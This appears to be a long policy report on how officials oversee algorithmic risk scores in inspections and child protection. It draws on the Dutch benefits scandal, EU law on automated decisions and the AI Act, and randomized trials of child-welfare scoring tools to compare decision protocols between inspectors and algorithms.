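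Harsh rules could also have produced the agency's real figure of 60 to 70 percent, so it is poor evidence that the model worked. The model also probably did not select most of the victims. By January 2024, about 5,500 of the people it had selected were recognized as victims of the scandal, while some 19,000 parents had received compensation by mid-2021.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as a case of biased officials meeting a biased algorithm. The records partly support that view, since officials searched by nationality on their own initiative. There is less support for the idea that officials trusted the score over evidence in front of them. They had no explanation of the score that they could have challenged, and under the rules, evidence of a parent's honesty often made no difference.

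### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions, such as when a law authorizes the decision and includes safeguards.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for an agency to argue that it complies with the law as long as an official signs each decision. The case involved a lender that refused someone a loan after receiving a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the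 case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

Under this ruling, an agency gets little protection from having officials who nearly always follow a score. If they agree with the score because it is good, the agency would need other evidence of real review, such as records of what officials examined before agreeing.

Article 22 of the GDPR is less likely to apply to most inspection scores than to a credit score. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it does not cover a score for a restaurant chain, though it may cover one for a self-employed cook. A routine visit also has a smaller effect than a refused loan, but this is less clear for a tax audit that lasts for months.

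The Dutch data protection authority gave advice on this question in October 2024. It considers that Article 22 does not forbid risk selection that only determines which files officials will examine. The Dutch interior ministry lists the authority's five conditions in a letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026):

1. The agency investigates possible discrimination beforehand and deals with it.
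2. It tests for discrimination regularly afterwards.
3. Any legal effects begin only after meaningful human involvement.
4. The selection has no other significant effects on the person.
5. If a decision follows, the person can find out that risk selection played a part.

The old benefits model would have failed to meet several of these conditions, although officials always made the final decision. It discriminated by nationality, and new applicants had to wait for their money. A rule that required only an official's involvement might have allowed it.

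The ministry's letter also summarizes interviews with public bodies, which said that an official always examines a selected file before any decision. But their decisions do not mention that risk selection played a part, and regular testing for discrimination is not yet standard. The interviews covered a limited group, and the bodies were describing their own conduct.

In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The ministry, however, considers risk selection essential for bodies that handle very large numbers of applications.

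### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act refers to automation bias by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight, which applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers, meaning the companies or agencies that develop them, must design them so that the person in charge can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
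- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Most scores for choosing inspections are probably not high-risk under the Act. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, mainly covers systems that assess individual people. As legislators adopted it in 2024, it applies to enforcement roughly as follows:

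| Use of the score | Is it on the list? |
|---|---|
| Ranking restaurants, buildings or workplaces for inspection | Not as such |
| Selecting firms for administrative tax audits | Not as such |
| Judging whether people qualify for public benefits, or reducing or reclaiming them | Yes |
| Profiling people in criminal investigations | Yes |

An explanatory passage in the Act adds that systems meant specifically for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities do not count as law-enforcement systems. That classification could change if a tax agency used the same score to find suspects for criminal prosecution. A model like the Dutch one would probably be high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but not those that profile people.

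The duties for systems on this list do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for systems built into regulated products, and mentions a grace period for some existing systems. The 2024 version of the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

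It is unclear how anyone would enforce a duty to enable awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty relies on a concept from psychology, but the law doesn't specify how to prove that a provider has met the duty. A provider might satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning that has no effect. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias.

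In its journal version, *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticizes how the Act divides responsibility, arguing that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can explain its score well, but the agency controls how much time inspectors have for each case and whether managers punish overrides. Article 26 places some duties on the agency, but it refers to automation bias less directly than Article 14 does.

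### Neutral criteria in American law

American law on inspections focuses more on an official's discretion than on a machine's. In 1975 a federal workplace-safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled for the firm in *Marshall v. Barlow's*.

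The Court allowed a warrant to rest on either specific evidence of a violation or a general enforcement plan based on "neutral sources", so the agency did not have to show that this firm had probably broken the law. The Court's examples of such sources were the spread of employees across industries in an area and how often the agency wanted to inspect each part of it. The justices wanted to keep field inspectors from having almost unlimited freedom to decide whom to search and when.

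A risk score could be part of such a plan if the agency set the criteria in advance and applied them to every firm. An inspector who overrides the score because of a credible complaint may also have grounds for a warrant, since the complaint is specific evidence. An inspector who overrides it on a hunch may have neither the plan nor specific evidence to support a warrant.

The ruling matters mainly when an owner refuses entry, and the Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in some closely regulated trades, such as gun sales. The Court did not consider statistical scores in the ruling. Criteria that are neutral in form can still produce odd results. Chicago's model, for example, ranked restaurants partly by how strict their inspectors were.

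### Can people do the oversight that the law expects?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examines 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argues that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, since an official appears to be there to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, that official may take the blame for a system that someone else chose.

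Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. They would need to show that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, with evidence from tests. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and decide whether to approve it.

The hotline study is the best evidence against the first part of this argument. Staff recognized many wrong scores in real cases, under normal working conditions. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that full automation would have been riskier because nobody would have compensated for the fault, though Green does not argue for full automation. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, also found that child protection workers who were given a score did not follow it mechanically. These results suggest that oversight can work where officials have their own information and enough time to use it,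 but they do not show that it will work in a tax office.

Another reply is that better training and working conditions could give officials the abilities they lack. The military study offers some support for this, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires a person in charge who has training and authority. Green's demand for evidence still seems reasonable. An agency that believes its training works could test it by adding deliberately wrong scores to practice cases and counting how many officials notice.

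The Dutch scandal supports Green's second point more strongly than his first. Officials reviewed every selected file, but only the agency's managers, parliament and the courts could remove nationality from the model or soften the rules.

Inspectors are better placed than benefits officials to catch a wrong alert because they visit the premises. But awareness won't help them catch a wrong low score at a restaurant they never enter.

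## Do results improve when officials see a score and keep the final say?

Child protection is the best source of evidence on whether a risk score improves results. Researchers can count harm even among families that officials left alone, because abuse may lead to a hospital admission, whereas a violation at an uninspected restaurant usually leaves no record. This avoids much of the selective labels problem. Agencies in three American counties have also shown officials a score in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in others.

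American child-protection agencies receive roughly four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect, according to Grimon and Mills. Like inspectors, staff have to choose which cases to visit, with only minutes to decide on each call.

Child-protection staff have a fresh report on each family, as at the Allegheny County hotline, but an inspector working from a list usually has no such report. The child-protection results therefore apply most directly to agencies deciding which complaints to follow up. Teams also make many of the child-protection decisions, while Boston's restaurant inspectors chose their visits individually.

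Officials in these studies made the final decision both with and without a score. The studies therefore measure what a score adds to human judgment but do not test what would happen if officials lost their discretion.

### The trial in a large Colorado county

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about six social workers met to discuss new reports and chose to investigate about 30 percent. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. It drew mostly on the family's earlier contact with the agency and used nothing from the new report.

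When a household was first reported, a computer randomly assigned it to one of two groups. Teams could see the scores of children in one group but not in the other. A child stayed in the same group if someone reported the family again, so the researchers could compare the groups over many months. Teams were free to ignore the tool, but they recorded a score in their notes in 73 percent of the cases where they could see one.

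The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills linked them to hospital records from the whole state and counted six kinds of visit:

- emergency and other urgent admissions
- injuries
- emergency visits that proper care might have prevented
- visits related to drugs or other substances
- diagnosed maltreatment
- assault or self-harm

For each kind, they converted a child's number of visits to a common scale:

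z = (child's visits − average without the tool) / standard deviation without the tool

They then averaged the six values and rescaled the result so that children whose scores stayed hidden had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lower value on this harm index means less harm.

The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time. Because teams did not use every available score, the effect when they did use one was probably closer to 0.07 (0.05 / 0.73). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than the rest.

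Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13, though this result is slightly more likely to be due to chance. Grimon and Mills report a larger fall of 29 percent in their abstract, probably based only on the 3,431 children referred in the first year, who had more time to appear in the hospital records. Their main results use the full sample because they had not registered the first-year restriction in advance.

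The number of extreme cases seems to have fallen the most. About 1.5 percent of the children whose scores stayed hidden were among the worst 1 percent on the harm index, compared with about 0.6 percent of the others. But the worst 1 percent is only about 47 children, and this comparison was not in the registered plan either. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool saved the public at least $1.25 million and cost about $280,000 over two years. Their savings estimate assumes the tool protected about 20 children from maltreatment, so it depends on the same small group.

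Caution is also warranted because the researchers registered the hospital outcomes in advance but not how they would combine them. Other combinations gave similar results, which chance alone would produce about 5 to 10 percent of the time. A coding error had also switched some families between groups. When Grimon and Mills made a pessimistic assumption about 80 children who had switched, the estimated effect shrank to 0.04 and became less certain. The tool probably reduced harm, but the evidence is too weak to put much weight on the exact size of the effect.

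### Better choices without closer agreement

The teams' decisions did not match the scores more closely when the teams could see them. With or without the tool, the teams investigated about the same share of children, and high-scoring children were about as likely to be investigated as low-scoring ones.

An earlier version of the paper reported that teams with the tool investigated fewer high-scoring children and more low-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills have withdrawn this finding, which came from including 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow meeting where staff did not use the tool.

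Harm could still fall if teams chose better among children with similar scores. Suppose 50 of 100 reported children have high scores and 50 have low ones, and a team without the tool investigates 15 from each group. With the tool, it still investigates 15 from each group but picks the children in the most danger. The agreement rate stays the same, but more of the children in danger get a visit.

Grimon and Mills tested for this by looking at the children whom teams decided not to investigate. Random assignment made children whose teams saw the scores and children whose teams did not about equally at risk beforehand, and none of these children had an investigation that could have protected them. Their later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the scores, which suggests that the tool helped teams recognize who was safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11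 percent of the children they visited when the team had used the tool, compared with 6 percent when it had not. Investigators normally did not know the scores, so the scores are unlikely to have made them search harder.

The tool may have helped by saving teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could spend more effort on the new report. Their notes mentioned siblings or custody in about 63 percent of cases with the tool and 59 percent without it. Words that placed events in time, such as "prior" and "immediate", also became slightly more common. Nearly all of the benefit came in difficult cases. The harm index fell by about 0.10 in the roughly half of cases where the notes expressed uncertainty, and did not change in the rest.

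It is less clear that the number itself mattered. Any reminder to consider the family's history might have had a similar effect. For 11 percent of the children in the group with the tool, the team tried to open the score but found it temporarily unavailable. These children fared about as well as those whose scores stayed hidden, which suggests the score did matter, but the estimate for these children is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the main one.

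Officials who agree with a score less often could also get better results. The county had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the year before the new report, so another visit may have added little. State law also requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a very low score.

The same can happen when an inspectorate sorts complaints. Suppose one restaurant has a long record of violations and a new complaint about a rude waiter, while another has a clean record and a complaint about undercooked chicken. If the score quickly summarizes the records, the inspector has more time to read the complaints and may rightly choose the second restaurant, even though this lowers the rate at which inspectors agree with the score.

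### Effects on different groups of children

In the Colorado trial, a racial gap in investigations of children with below-median scores nearly disappeared when teams had the tool. Teams without it were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child in this group than other children in the group. This result contrasts with the common concern that these tools learn from biased decisions and then direct more investigations at Black and poor families.

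The trial included only 170 Black children, however, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Grimon and Mills had planned to use the full scale from 1 to 20 instead of dividing scores at the median. With the full scale, the reduction in the gap is smaller and could easily be due to chance.

The estimates for harm are also uncertain. Without the tool, the harm index was higher for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children in families that received food assistance. The tool appears to have narrowed these gaps by 55 to 82 percent, but none of the changes is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but that result came from a problem with a software command.

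*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines the same concern in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. According to Grimon and Mills, an earlier draft found that racial gaps in the agency's interventions narrowed after the county introduced the tool, but results for children's welfare were less clear. The county did not assign the tool at random, so other changes at the time could have contributed.

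### Supervisors in Northampton County

In another Pennsylvania county, officials did shift their decisions towards the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the experiment gave them a risk score alongside the standard case records.

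Access to the score led to more services and more foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

The fall in later reports is encouraging, but reports are a less direct measure of harm than hospital visits. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents, so people have less reason to report them. Services may increase reports, because they bring a family into contact with more people who might notice a problem.

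The Colorado trial shows how noisy this measure can be. New reports from the police, which are relatively reliable, were 12.5 percent lower with the tool, while those from education professionals were 7.6 percent higher. Neither difference was statistically clear. Grimon and Mills would have found no measurable benefit if they had relied on reports alone.

The additional placements are also hard to interpret, because removing a child from home can do harm. If a score predicts placement, and supervisors respond to high scores by placing more children, the score will seem more accurate even if some placements were unnecessary. Inspection scores may also seem more accurate than they are if inspectors search high-scoring restaurants more thoroughly.

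### A score that appeared only in the morning

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found smaller effects in a large county in the western United States. Teams there met in the morning and the afternoon to decide which reports to investigate. From December 2021 they could see a risk score in the morning meetings but not in the afternoon ones, because of a technical limit in the county's software.

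The data run from October 2020 to September 2023 and contain about 130,000 observations, each representing one child in one report. The main estimates of how the tool affected decisions to investigate use only 6,845 of these. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool modestly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and had no such effect on higher-risk ones.

The detailed results varied across the tool's five score bands. After adjustment for the supervisor, the date and the details of the report, use of the tool was associated with an investigation rate about 9 percentage points lower in both the "low" and "medium" bands. There was no clear change in the "very low" band or the two highest.

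Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the tool moved some low-risk cases from formal investigation to a less intrusive assessment. In their simplest estimates, formal investigations in the "low" band fell by about 16 points. After the same adjustments, the fall was only about 1 point, so the larger estimate may reflect differences between the cases more than the tool's effect.

The way the tool displayed scores may itself have slightly influenced which reports teams investigated. When a score crossed from "high" to "very high", its colour changed from orange to red. Teams were more likely to investigate reports just above that line than nearly identical ones just below it. Most other boundaries had no visible effect on investigations, and crossing from "very low" to "low" was unexpectedly associated with fewer of them.

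#### Why the comparison is weak

Morning and afternoon sessions differed in more than access to the score. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk scores were the same. To allow for such differences, researchers often compare the change in one group with the change in the other:

effect = (morning after − morning before) − (afternoon after − afternoon before)

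Haim and Vaithianathan present this as their design, but they also write that they could not separate the sessions throughout the study because the timestamps were unreliable, which made this kind of comparison impossible. The estimates could therefore partly reflect other differences between the sessions.

The study also does not establish whether children became safer. In one comparison, children were 3 percentage points less likely to be the subject of another report within two years if the team had used the tool. In another, covering fewer cases, they were 5 points more likely.

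#### Why the effects faded

The tool's effects were concentrated in its early months, even though teams consulted it more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have learned from it or learned to disregard it. The model may also have become less accurate as conditions changed after the pandemic.

If staff had learned from the scores, their decisions should have stayed better than before even without the tool, but if they had begun to ignore them, their decisions should have returned to the old pattern. An agency could distinguish these two explanations by hiding the scores in a random sample of cases every few months and comparing the results.

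It may not be unusual for gains to fade. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) also found an early gain in accuracy that partly faded. In the Colorado trial, the reduction in harm was similar across the first three quarters of children to enter the sample and absent for the last quarter. Grimon and Mills think this is because the last children had too little time to appear in the hospital records, but a real decline in the benefit would produce much the same pattern.

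### The Douglas County trial

Douglas County, Colorado, began the earliest of these trials. It introduced its tool through a year-long randomized trial starting in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The tool used child-welfare records and data on families' eligibility for public benefits.

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman studied the trial in *Does Access to an Algorithmic Decision-Making Tool Change Child Protective Service Caseworkers' Investigation Decisions?*, presented at an American Economic Association conference. Chance determined which teams had the tool on which days, so if a family was reported twice, a team with the score might handle the first report and a team without it the second.

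This design can show how a score affects a single decision, but it is poorly suited to measuring effects on children over time. If half of the meetings had the tool, a family with three reports would have an 87.5 percent chance (1 − 0.5³) of at least one meeting with it, so few families with repeated reports would remain as a comparison group. Grimon and Mills assigned whole households to avoid this problem.

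In transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in the county, high scores changed only two decisions in 207 reports, which suggests that the effect on decisions was small.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Who could see the score, and when | How access varied | Length | Cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Teams choosing which reports to investigate | At random, by household | 17 months | 4,681 children | Harm index 0.05 standard deviations lower, with no closer agreement with the score |
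| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors deciding which cases need closer scrutiny | At random | 14 months | 4,752 referrals | More services and placements at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Teams choosing which reports to investigate | Mornings only, not at random | About 20 months with the tool | 6,845 observations in the main estimates | About 9 points fewer investigations in two of five risk bands, fading over time |
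| Douglas County trial | Teams choosing which reports to investigate | At random, by team and day | Planned for one year | 207 reports in the transcripts | Two decisions changed by high scores |

The studies conflict less than the last column suggests, because they measured different things. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at how often teams investigated high-scoring children, they would have concluded that the tool did nothing. Choices among children with similar scores may also have improved in the western county and Douglas County, but the evidence there mostly concerns whether decisions changed with the score. Hospital records might have shown a benefit that these measures missed, or confirmed that there was none.

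The type of decision may also matter. Teams choosing which reports to investigate are responding to a new allegation, and the law often determines what they must do. A supervisor deciding how closely to monitor a family may have more reason to consider long-term risk, which these scores are designed to predict. That could explain why decisions followed the score more closely in Northampton County, though no study has compared the two types of decision directly.

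Preparation could be another reason. Workers in the Colorado trial helped design the tool, knew what it left out, and practised on examples where the score alone would have led them to the wrong decision. In the western county, the agency told session leaders to treat the score as additional information. Staff there took part in screening only several times a month, so many had little practice with it.

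Chance could explain some of the remaining differences. The effects are small, and even the Colorado trial was barely large enough to detect its main result. A repeat of that trial could easily find no clear effect even if the tool worked just as well.

The studies are also not fully independent of each other. Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial, worked on the one in Douglas County, and co-wrote the study in the western county. The results may reflect the strengths and weaknesses of one family of tools, and a score for restaurants or factories could work differently.

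### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

None of these studies had a group of cases that the algorithm decided alone, so they can show that officials did better with a score than without one, but not that they did better than the algorithm would have by itself. This matters because most of the bail judges who could override an algorithm did worse than it would have.

Grimon and Mills tried to fill this gap with a simulation, using the children whose scores the teams never saw:

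1. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30 percent, the same share as the teams.
2. Where the algorithm and the team agreed, they used the harm that the hospitals had actually recorded.
3. Where only the team had investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit. This assumption favours the algorithm.
4. Where only the algorithm would have investigated, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the child's recorded harm and tried a range of values for it.

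Children did somewhat better when teams used the score than when the simulated algorithm decided alone, unless an investigation reduced harm by more than about one standard deviation, which would be an implausibly large benefit. The difference was too small to be statistically significant, so the simulation does not prove that the teams improved on the algorithm, but it does make it less likely that their discretion did much harm.

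The simulated algorithm would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did. The extra investigations did not appear to protect those children any better.

A related analysis examined whether the county should have required an investigation for every child with a very high score. Without the tool, children who had the top score of 20 but received no investigation later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams could see the score, such children's index was about 0.1 above the average. Teams with the tool were apparently already finding most of the high-scoring children in serious danger, so a strict rule would mostly have added investigations of the others. But few children have a score of 20, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

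Another reason the simulation may overstate the algorithm's performance is that it assumes every score is correct. A person with access to other information can sometimes catch a faulty score, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found at the Allegheny County hotline.

On the other hand, the simulation tests only a score based on family history. The developers could not use the text of new reports because the state's servers did not hold it, and the county also wanted to leave some of the information to its staff. An algorithm that also used the new allegation might do considerably better alone. It might also add less to a team's judgment, because the team would know less that the score did not already reflect.

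A real trial of the algorithm alone would have been illegal in this county. State law requires teams to investigate certain allegations whatever the score, and it does not let them investigate a family merely because the score is high.

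## How should the decision be divided between inspector and algorithm?

An agency that uses a risk score must decide how much say its inspectors keep over whom to visit. Its decision protocol is the written rules on who decides what, in which order and with what information, and on how officials record and check departures from the score. If these rules are vague, officials have to decide for themselves how much weight to give the score. In *The goldilocks problem*, Bosk and Feely (2020) examined how two American states set policy for the same child-welfare risk assessment. They attribute the differences in its use to state policy and the tool itself, not to individual workers. In their account, the tool gives very little guidance for when statistical prediction and professional judgment conflict.

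### Six protocols

The main options run from the weakest role for the score to the strongest:

| Protocol | Error it curbs | Error it invites | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional list | Over-reliance | Under-reliance, because inspectors can ignore the list | A new or weak score, and inspectors who know their premises well |
| Default list with free override | Neglect of the score out of habit | Overrides that leave no record | A fairly good score and frequent private information |
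| Override only with a recorded reason | Casual overrides | Following the score to avoid paperwork | An agency with staff to read the reasons |
| Fixed quota of discretionary visits | Large losses from poor overrides | Weak choices that fill the quota, or good ones that exceed it | A steady number of visits each month |
| Override only with a second person's approval | Careless or corrupt overrides | Over-reliance and delay | Rare decisions with serious consequences |
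| Full automation of the choice | Under-reliance and inconsistency | Loss of private information, and data faults that nobody catches | A well-measured outcome about which officials know little extra |

Boston used two of these. Its 2016 pilot gave inspectors a default list that they could freely override, and they skipped most of the restaurants that only a model had ranked highly. A default has little effect if nobody notices when an inspector departs from it. The city's later spreadsheet was an optional list.

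Requiring inspectors to record a reason for each override makes overriding slightly more work, which should discourage weak overrides but may also discourage good ones. An agency can reduce this problem by also asking for a short explanation in a random sample of cases where the inspector followed the score.

A monthly quota of discretionary visits limits the harm from bad choices. If inspectors' choices have a hit rate 10 percentage points below the score's, 20 discretionary visits a month will produce two fewer hits on average than 20 visits chosen by score, however confident the inspectors are. The quota also gives inspectors some control, and in experiments people accepted an imperfect model more readily when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. However, the number of good reasons to override the score varies from month to month. An inspector with five good tip-offs may fill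 the other 15 visits with hunches, so the agency should let inspectors give up unused visits and assign those by score.

A second person can catch an override made for the inspector's convenience or to help a friend's business. But a supervisor who has only the file cannot easily judge what the inspector saw at the premises, and may approve everything or nothing. Full automation avoids these difficulties in choosing premises, though the inspector still decides how thoroughly to search. It worked well for valuing most property in Dakar, where the formula used good data and officials knew little that the data didn't cover. But where a score has direct legal effects on people, the law may require real human involvement.

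### Who still has a reason to find things out

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) point out in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that giving the decision to an algorithm has a hidden drawback, because officials who seldom decide have less reason to learn about the cases. In their mathematical model of an organization, either a human agent or an AI makes the final decision, and the other reports what it has learned.

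In terms of inspection, let B be the value to the agency of visiting the best premises. The algorithm identifies these premises with probability E. The inspector learns enough to make a choice with probability e, which depends on effort, and then prefers premises worth αB to the agency, where α is at most 1. If neither of them learns anything, the agency gains nothing. The agency can then expect:

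inspector decides: eαB + (1 − e)EB

algorithm decides: EB + (1 − E)eαB

If the inspector put in the same effort whoever decided, the algorithm should decide whenever α is below 1, because its choice is worth more to the agency. But the inspector puts in less effort and learns less when the algorithm decides, because the inspector's knowledge then matters only in cases where the algorithm fails.

The following invented numbers use a simple version of the model, in which each extra bit of effort is harder for the inspector than the last. The best choice is worth 100 points to the agency, and the inspector's favourite is worth 80.

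| How often the algorithm finds the best choice | Who decides | How often the inspector learns enough | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Inspector | 60% | 68 |
| 50% | Algorithm | 40% | 66 |
| 80% | Inspector | 48% | 80 |
| 80% | Algorithm | 16% | 83 |

With the weaker algorithm, the agency does better if the inspector decides. The inspector makes less effort when the algorithm decides, which lowers the value from 74 to 66. With the stronger algorithm, the agency does better if the algorithm decides, despite the lost effort. In the model, the algorithm should always decide when E is at least α.

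A better algorithm also reduces inspectors' effort when they make the decision, because they can fall back on it. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organization may sometimes gain from a deliberately less reliable AI, or from one whose choices the agent dislikes, because people then work harder to avoid depending on it. A public agency would find this hard to defend, and it would send inspectors to the wrong premises. Letting inspectors choose some visits themselves gives them a reason to keep learning without making the score less reliable.

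The model contains no data on real officials. It also assumes that they gather information only to get the outcome they prefer, whereas many inspectors presumably care about finding hazards. It is mainly useful as a warning that a trial lasting a few weeks can miss a drawback, because inspectors who have just received a score still have the knowledge they built up without it.

The person who decides in practice may also differ from the one named in the written rules. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarizes the distinction that the economists Aghion and Tirole draw between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. An inspector who may override any score but has only two minutes per file has formal authority but little real authority. Senegal's tax inspectors were in the opposite position. The programme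 assigned them cases that the algorithm had chosen, but they left many unopened.

### Recording a view before seeing the score

If inspectors write down their own choices before they see the score, the agency can later tell which visits the score changed, and the score can't shape the inspectors' first impressions. Asking for a view on every premises would take a lot of time, so an agency could ask each inspector for a short list, as Boston did, or ask about a random sample of cases.

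Recording a decision before seeing an algorithm's recommendation does not ensure that people keep using what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 752 people acted as hiring managers. For each candidate, they made a decision alone, saw an AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct one. In the last 20 rounds, they also learned how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, information the AI never had. Before those rounds, they trained again on ten past hiring decisions that included this information, so that they could see it mattered.

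*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* found that people who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it more and made less use of a fact that they had and the AI lacked. They had already committed to a decision, so they were not using the explanation to avoid thinking about the case. A fluent argument about the recorded facts may instead draw attention away from the unrecorded one.

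The participants were not officials, and the missing fact was easy to find. Inspectors may find private information harder to set aside if it comes from a visit, or easier to forget if that visit was two years ago. Still, the result suggests that inspectors should record the fact itself, as well as their choice, before they see the score. The form could include the question "What do you know about these premises that is not in the file?" and later display the answer next to the score.

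### Showing what the model has and lacks

*Man and machine* (2026) sets out a framework for AI in court decisions that separates the characteristics an algorithm records from those it does not observe. Judges may use both, and may also weigh aims other than accurate prediction. A list of the score's inputs would show inspectors which characteristics the algorithm already records. Such a list would also have shown the Douglas County caseworkers who blamed a high score on parents' criminal records that the score did not use those records.

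For a restaurant, the screen might show:

- Used in the score: violations up to 30 June, age of the business, type of licence, time since the last inspection.
- Not used: changes of owner since 30 June, this week's complaints, what food the kitchen handles, how many people it serves.

Showing only the facts that seem most important for each restaurant would save space but can mislead inspectors. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that selects which facts to reveal. Some people take these facts at face value, while others also consider why the algorithm selected them. The best selection for the second group is more complex and may confuse the first. Suppose a screen mentions the refrigerator only when it has a recorded fault. An inspector who knows this rule can infer that an unmentioned refrigerator has no recorded fault, but one who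 doesn't know it may think nobody checked. Showing the same inputs in the same order for every restaurant avoids this problem.

### Reason codes and missing facts

A reason code is a short category that the inspector selects when overriding the score. It is useful only if each code leads the agency to do something different:

| Reason for the override | Example | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
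| Wrong record | The restaurant has closed | Corrects the data and removes the visit |
| Recent change | A new owner has taken over | Looks for a register that would show such changes sooner |
| Missing fact | The shop sells only packaged food | Tests whether the fact predicts violations |
| Consequences | The kitchen serves a nursing home | Gives more weight to harm when ranking premises |
| Travel | The visit would take half a day | Plans a better route |
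| Other | The inspector explains in a sentence | Adds a code if the same explanation recurs |

The missing-fact field can improve the next model. If inspectors enter "packaged food only" 40 times in a year, the agency should collect this fact for every food shop, perhaps through a question on the licence form. The 40 entries cover only shops that inspectors wanted to skip, so a model that relied on them alone would treat every other shop as if it handled open food.

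Interviews can supply such facts more quickly. In *The potential and risks of data-driven risk-based inspection for regulatory oversight*, a master's thesis written with the Dutch nuclear safety authority, Verspeek (2026) turned inspectors' unwritten knowledge into risk factors. These covered measurable features of the licence holders, their behaviour and outside conditions such as unemployment. In the thesis's simulations, no single change stopped inspectors from missing high-risk licence holders, but better data had the most potential to reduce the number missed. Adding inspectors had a strong short-term effect but needed more money.

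### Documented exceptions

A reason code records why an inspector departed from the score. It is one kind of documented exception, in which an official departs from a rule or score and records the reason. In GovTech's *Analytics with a Side of Discretion*, Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, took the term from the legal scholar William Simon and applied it to restaurant inspection. Goldsmith wanted inspectors to be free to depart from rigid checklists when a rule did not serve public health, as long as they openly recorded what they did instead. He argued that mobile devices and data analysis made this freedom safer to grant because managers could see how inspectors used it.

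That article is an opinion piece about rules and does not test the idea. Unlike a rule, a score is only a probability, so a clean restaurant with a 30 percent score is not an exception to the score. An exception has to rest on a fact that changes the estimate or on an aim the score leaves out.

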